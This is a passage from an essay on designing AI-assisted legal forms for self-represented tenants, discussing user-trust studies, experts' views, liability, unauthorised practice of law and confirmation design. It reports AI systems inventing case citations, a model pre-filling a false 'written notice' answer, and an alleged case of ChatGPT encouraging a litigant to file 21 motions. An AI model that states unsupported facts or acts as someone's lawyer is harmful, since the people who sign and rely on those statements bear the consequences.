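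The interviews point to a subtler loss of control. One participant said that checking the chatbot against the PDF felt like "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". A highlight review could have the same effect on the tenant, who would respond to the model's version of events and might never go back over her own.

### Trusting citations without opening them

Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, observed people using a system that lets the public read, question and propose changes to laws and policies on AI. Users could check the model's answers with one click on a numbered citation, which opens the passage in the original document.

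The 24 participants, aged 18 to 24, worked with a New York law on automated hiring and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. In the main version of the study, they read each text for three minutes, explored it with the AI for nine, then answered questions about it aloud with the AI hidden. Hiding the AI during questions would also suit a trial of legal forms, because it separates what users have understood from what they can read off the screen.

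Gaikwad and colleagues had shown participants how to open a citation, but having citations rarely led participants to check the sources. One called citations a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." Another said that being able to see and click on citations increased their trust. These are themes from interviews, and the researchers don't report how many citations each participant opened.

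The system also suggested follow-up questions, which affected what people explored. One participant clicked on a suggestion about the chatbot bill's 60-day rule for keeping data, then made that rule one of their own proposed clarifications. Yet participants regarded their final judgments as their own. One said, "I felt like I was the one who was making my own thoughts." That may well be true, but a program can influence which issues people consider even when they make up their own minds about each one.

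Any legal form does this to some extent, since a tenant who could list the relevant questions herself would hardly need the website. But she should be able to raise something the form leaves out. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend presenting suggested questions as options and leaving room for the reader's own. They would also put the cited passage beside each claim and ask readers to confirm a key provision before drafting anything. They have not yet tested these changes. On the deposit website, a box for "anything else that happened" might prompt the tenant to mention the list of deductions she dismissed as nonsense.

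### What legal experts would let a model do

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) examines legal experts' views on how much a model should decide. In August 2023, the researchers held seven workshops with 20 experts, 12 of them practising attorneys. They collected 33 realistic questions from laypeople, some from a legal advice forum on Reddit. Each expert picked a few and chose among seven kinds of reply, ranging from a content warning or refusal to a recommended action.

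Most choices fell in the middle of the range, where the model supplies information or helps the user work through the question. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose to have the model recommend an action. Experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers.

Many of the experts distinguished legal information, which states a rule, from legal opinion, which applies the rule to somebody's facts. By that standard, the model's "yes" at question 4 is a legal opinion, even though it looks like a completed box, because it treats "I told him" as meeting a requirement of written notice. The question "Was that in writing?" is closer to information. Several experts liked the idea of a model that asks follow-up questions, but one thought that narrowing down the facts and applying rules already went too far: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

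Experts also worried about who would be liable for mistakes. A lawyer can be liable even for informal suggestions, while an AI company's terms of service may make the user bear the loss. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the experts' complaints about invented cases are less relevant now, but better accuracy does not settle who pays for the remaining errors.

They also raised confidentiality. Conversations with a chatbot usually lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent may be able to obtain them. If the tenant signs a claim that she gave written notice, the landlord might use what she first typed to challenge it. The same record could help her show that the program introduced the error, which is a good reason for the website to give her a copy.

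### Who answers for the statement

The tenant signs the claim, so the court will hold her to it. American judges have already held litigants responsible for AI-generated legal citations. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions*, a 2025 white paper from the National Center for State Courts, describes a Colorado appeal in which a self-represented litigant's brief cited cases that did not exist. The court imposed no penalty, but it refused to let him file a corrected brief and warned that it might punish the next offender. Another court ordered a litigant to confirm in every future filing that he had scrupulously reviewed his citations. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, a Brooklyn court expected self-represented litigants to follow the same rules on AI as attorneys.

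Those people got the law wrong. A judge may have less sympathy for a tenant who misstates her own actions, because she could have checked that statement without a legal database.

It is disputed whether the software company shares the responsibility. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois for practising law without a licence. A woman had settled a disability claim with Nippon and then tried to undo the settlement. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her and helped her file 21 motions. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the complaint should be against people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). If courts applied that reasoning to form-filling tools, the tenant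 could be solely responsible for a sentence she did not write.

### Coaching and unlicensed practice

When software helps litigants write factual statements, Lauritsen and Westermann expect critics to also accuse its developer of unauthorised practice of law, or even of "coaching the witness".

The coaching charge has some force in the deposit claim. A witness should report what she remembers, but the website shows the tenant a yes, already filled in and worth $2,400 to her, and asks her to approve it. On a paper form, she would have to tick an empty box marked "I gave written notice" herself, though the label arguably prompts her too, since it reveals which answer helps.

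Critics argue that unauthorised practice of law depends on the work done, regardless of the tool. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* quotes a judge who wrote that preparing a document with a computer program "does not change the essence of the transaction". It also quotes a commentator, Wendel, who says that a human who drafted pleadings or gave legal advice would clearly be practising law. Licensing gives clients a trained adviser and someone to hold responsible. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* draws the line by what a system is built to do, regardless of its accuracy or disclaimers. A website built to apply a legal rule to one tenant's facts could fail that test.

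For the opposite case, Lauritsen and Westermann refer readers to Lauritsen's essay *Unauthorized Help* (2024). In it, he argues that legal software bears little resemblance to a lawyer's work and is rarely presented as a lawyer. He argues that lawyers can serve only a small fraction of the people who need help, so banning useful tools because a few give bad information would hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. He also considers software a form of expression that deserves the same constitutional protection as a self-help book. Consumer protection law would still apply to companies that deceive their customers.

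Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, add that licensing rules protect the public but also shield lawyers from competition. They write that many disputes begin when a lawyer reports a competitor rather than when a customer complains of harm.

Lauritsen concedes that generative AI complicates his argument. His 2013 version relied partly on developers writing such programs in advance and on the same input always producing the same response, but language models can answer the same prompt differently. He still thinks they deserve protection as products of human ingenuity. In a model-assisted form, his older argument fits the lawyer's tree well but not the model's inferences. A website that asks question 4 and leaves the answer blank is therefore easier to defend against both accusations.

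Some states have sought a compromise. North Carolina allows interactive software to generate legal documents once a local lawyer has reviewed it. Colorado's rules treat running software that exercises "legal judgment" as practising law, but in September 2025 the state's regulator adopted a policy of generally not prosecuting providers who meet certain conditions. Under the policy, which Bednarz and colleagues reprint, a lawyer must supervise the work or oversee its quality, and users must acknowledge that they are not getting a lawyer's advice. The provider must also take reasonable steps to prevent errors and warn users about them. The policy excludes most matters that could lead to imprisonment and those involving a child's safety, and the regulator can change it.

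The tenant learns from the acknowledgment what kind of service she is using. But it doesn't help her with question 4, and she could click through it as easily as any other notice.

### How much to ask the tenant to confirm

More confirmation steps give the tenant more chances to object, but each one takes effort, and a long series may become routine clicking. Colorado's Legal Technology Advisory Committee is drafting guidance on AI for self-represented litigants. Its working document, *Outline of Issues* (2026), describes an "autonomy illusion", in which a tool appears to empower people but replaces their judgment with confident recommendations they feel unable to contest. It also cautions against so many warnings, checks and compulsory steps that only sophisticated users can benefit. It proposes, among other things, that the software do as much of the checking as possible itself and make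 sure it has enough facts before it answers.

The table compares three designs for the deposit claim. In the second, the lawyer who wrote the tree chose questions 4, 7 and 8 for confirmation.

| What the tenant confirms | Decisions | Written notice (question 4) | Landlord's list of deductions (question 7) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 8 | She sees the full question among several obvious ones | She sees the full question | Approval may become a habit |
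| Selected answers | 3 | The question stands out | The question stands out | Nobody checks a wrong answer that is not on the list |
| A plain-language summary | 1 | "In writing" is two words in a paragraph | One clause states that no list arrived | A single click approves every fact |

Having the tenant confirm every answer is probably less safe than it looks. She stated five of the eight facts outright, so most of her clicks would approve something obviously true. A run of easy approvals is unlikely to make anyone more alert, and the caseworkers in the food-benefits experiment followed most suggestions whatever their quality.

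Asking only about decisive answers doesn't shorten the list here, because reversing any one of the eight answers would stop the $2,400 claim. Asking only about answers where the model's confidence is low would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and probably the tenant's own mistake about the rent at question 8. So the lawyer should choose which answers to ask about, based on where people and models tend to make mistakes. Question 5 can stay off the list if the website calculates the answer from the date of the written notice.

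To compare the first two designs with invented numbers, suppose a form has three risky answers, each wrong 20% of the time, and five safe ones, each wrong 1% of the time. The form then has 0.65 errors on average. A tenant who confirms only the risky answers and corrects 60% of the errors among them removes an average of 0.36 errors per form. A tenant who confirms all eight answers has to correct more than about 55% of the errors to remove more. The longer review is therefore worse if the five extra decisions lower the tenant's correction rate by more than about five percentage points.

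The result depends heavily on which questions are on the short list. If the list leaves out one of the three risky answers, reviewing it removes only 0.24 errors per form, and the full review is better as long as she corrects more than 37% of the errors. No study has measured how quickly attention falls as a legal form adds confirmations.

A summary takes the least effort to read. For the deposit claim, it might say, "You moved out on 31 March and gave your landlord your new address in writing that day. He kept your $1,200 deposit and sent no list of deductions. You owe no rent." The tenant can read this in a few seconds, and it closely matches what the judge will see. But it sounds like her own story, and the false detail is easy to miss among the true ones. It also replaces her account with a smoother one just before she signs.

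A better summary would separate her words from the model's additions: "You wrote that you told him where you live now. You did not say whether that was in writing, and your claim depends on it." The website could ask questions 4, 7 and 8 first, leave them blank until she answers, and then show her the summary. She would then make four decisions instead of eight. The website should also let her save the form without filing it, because she may need to search her phone for a text message before answering.
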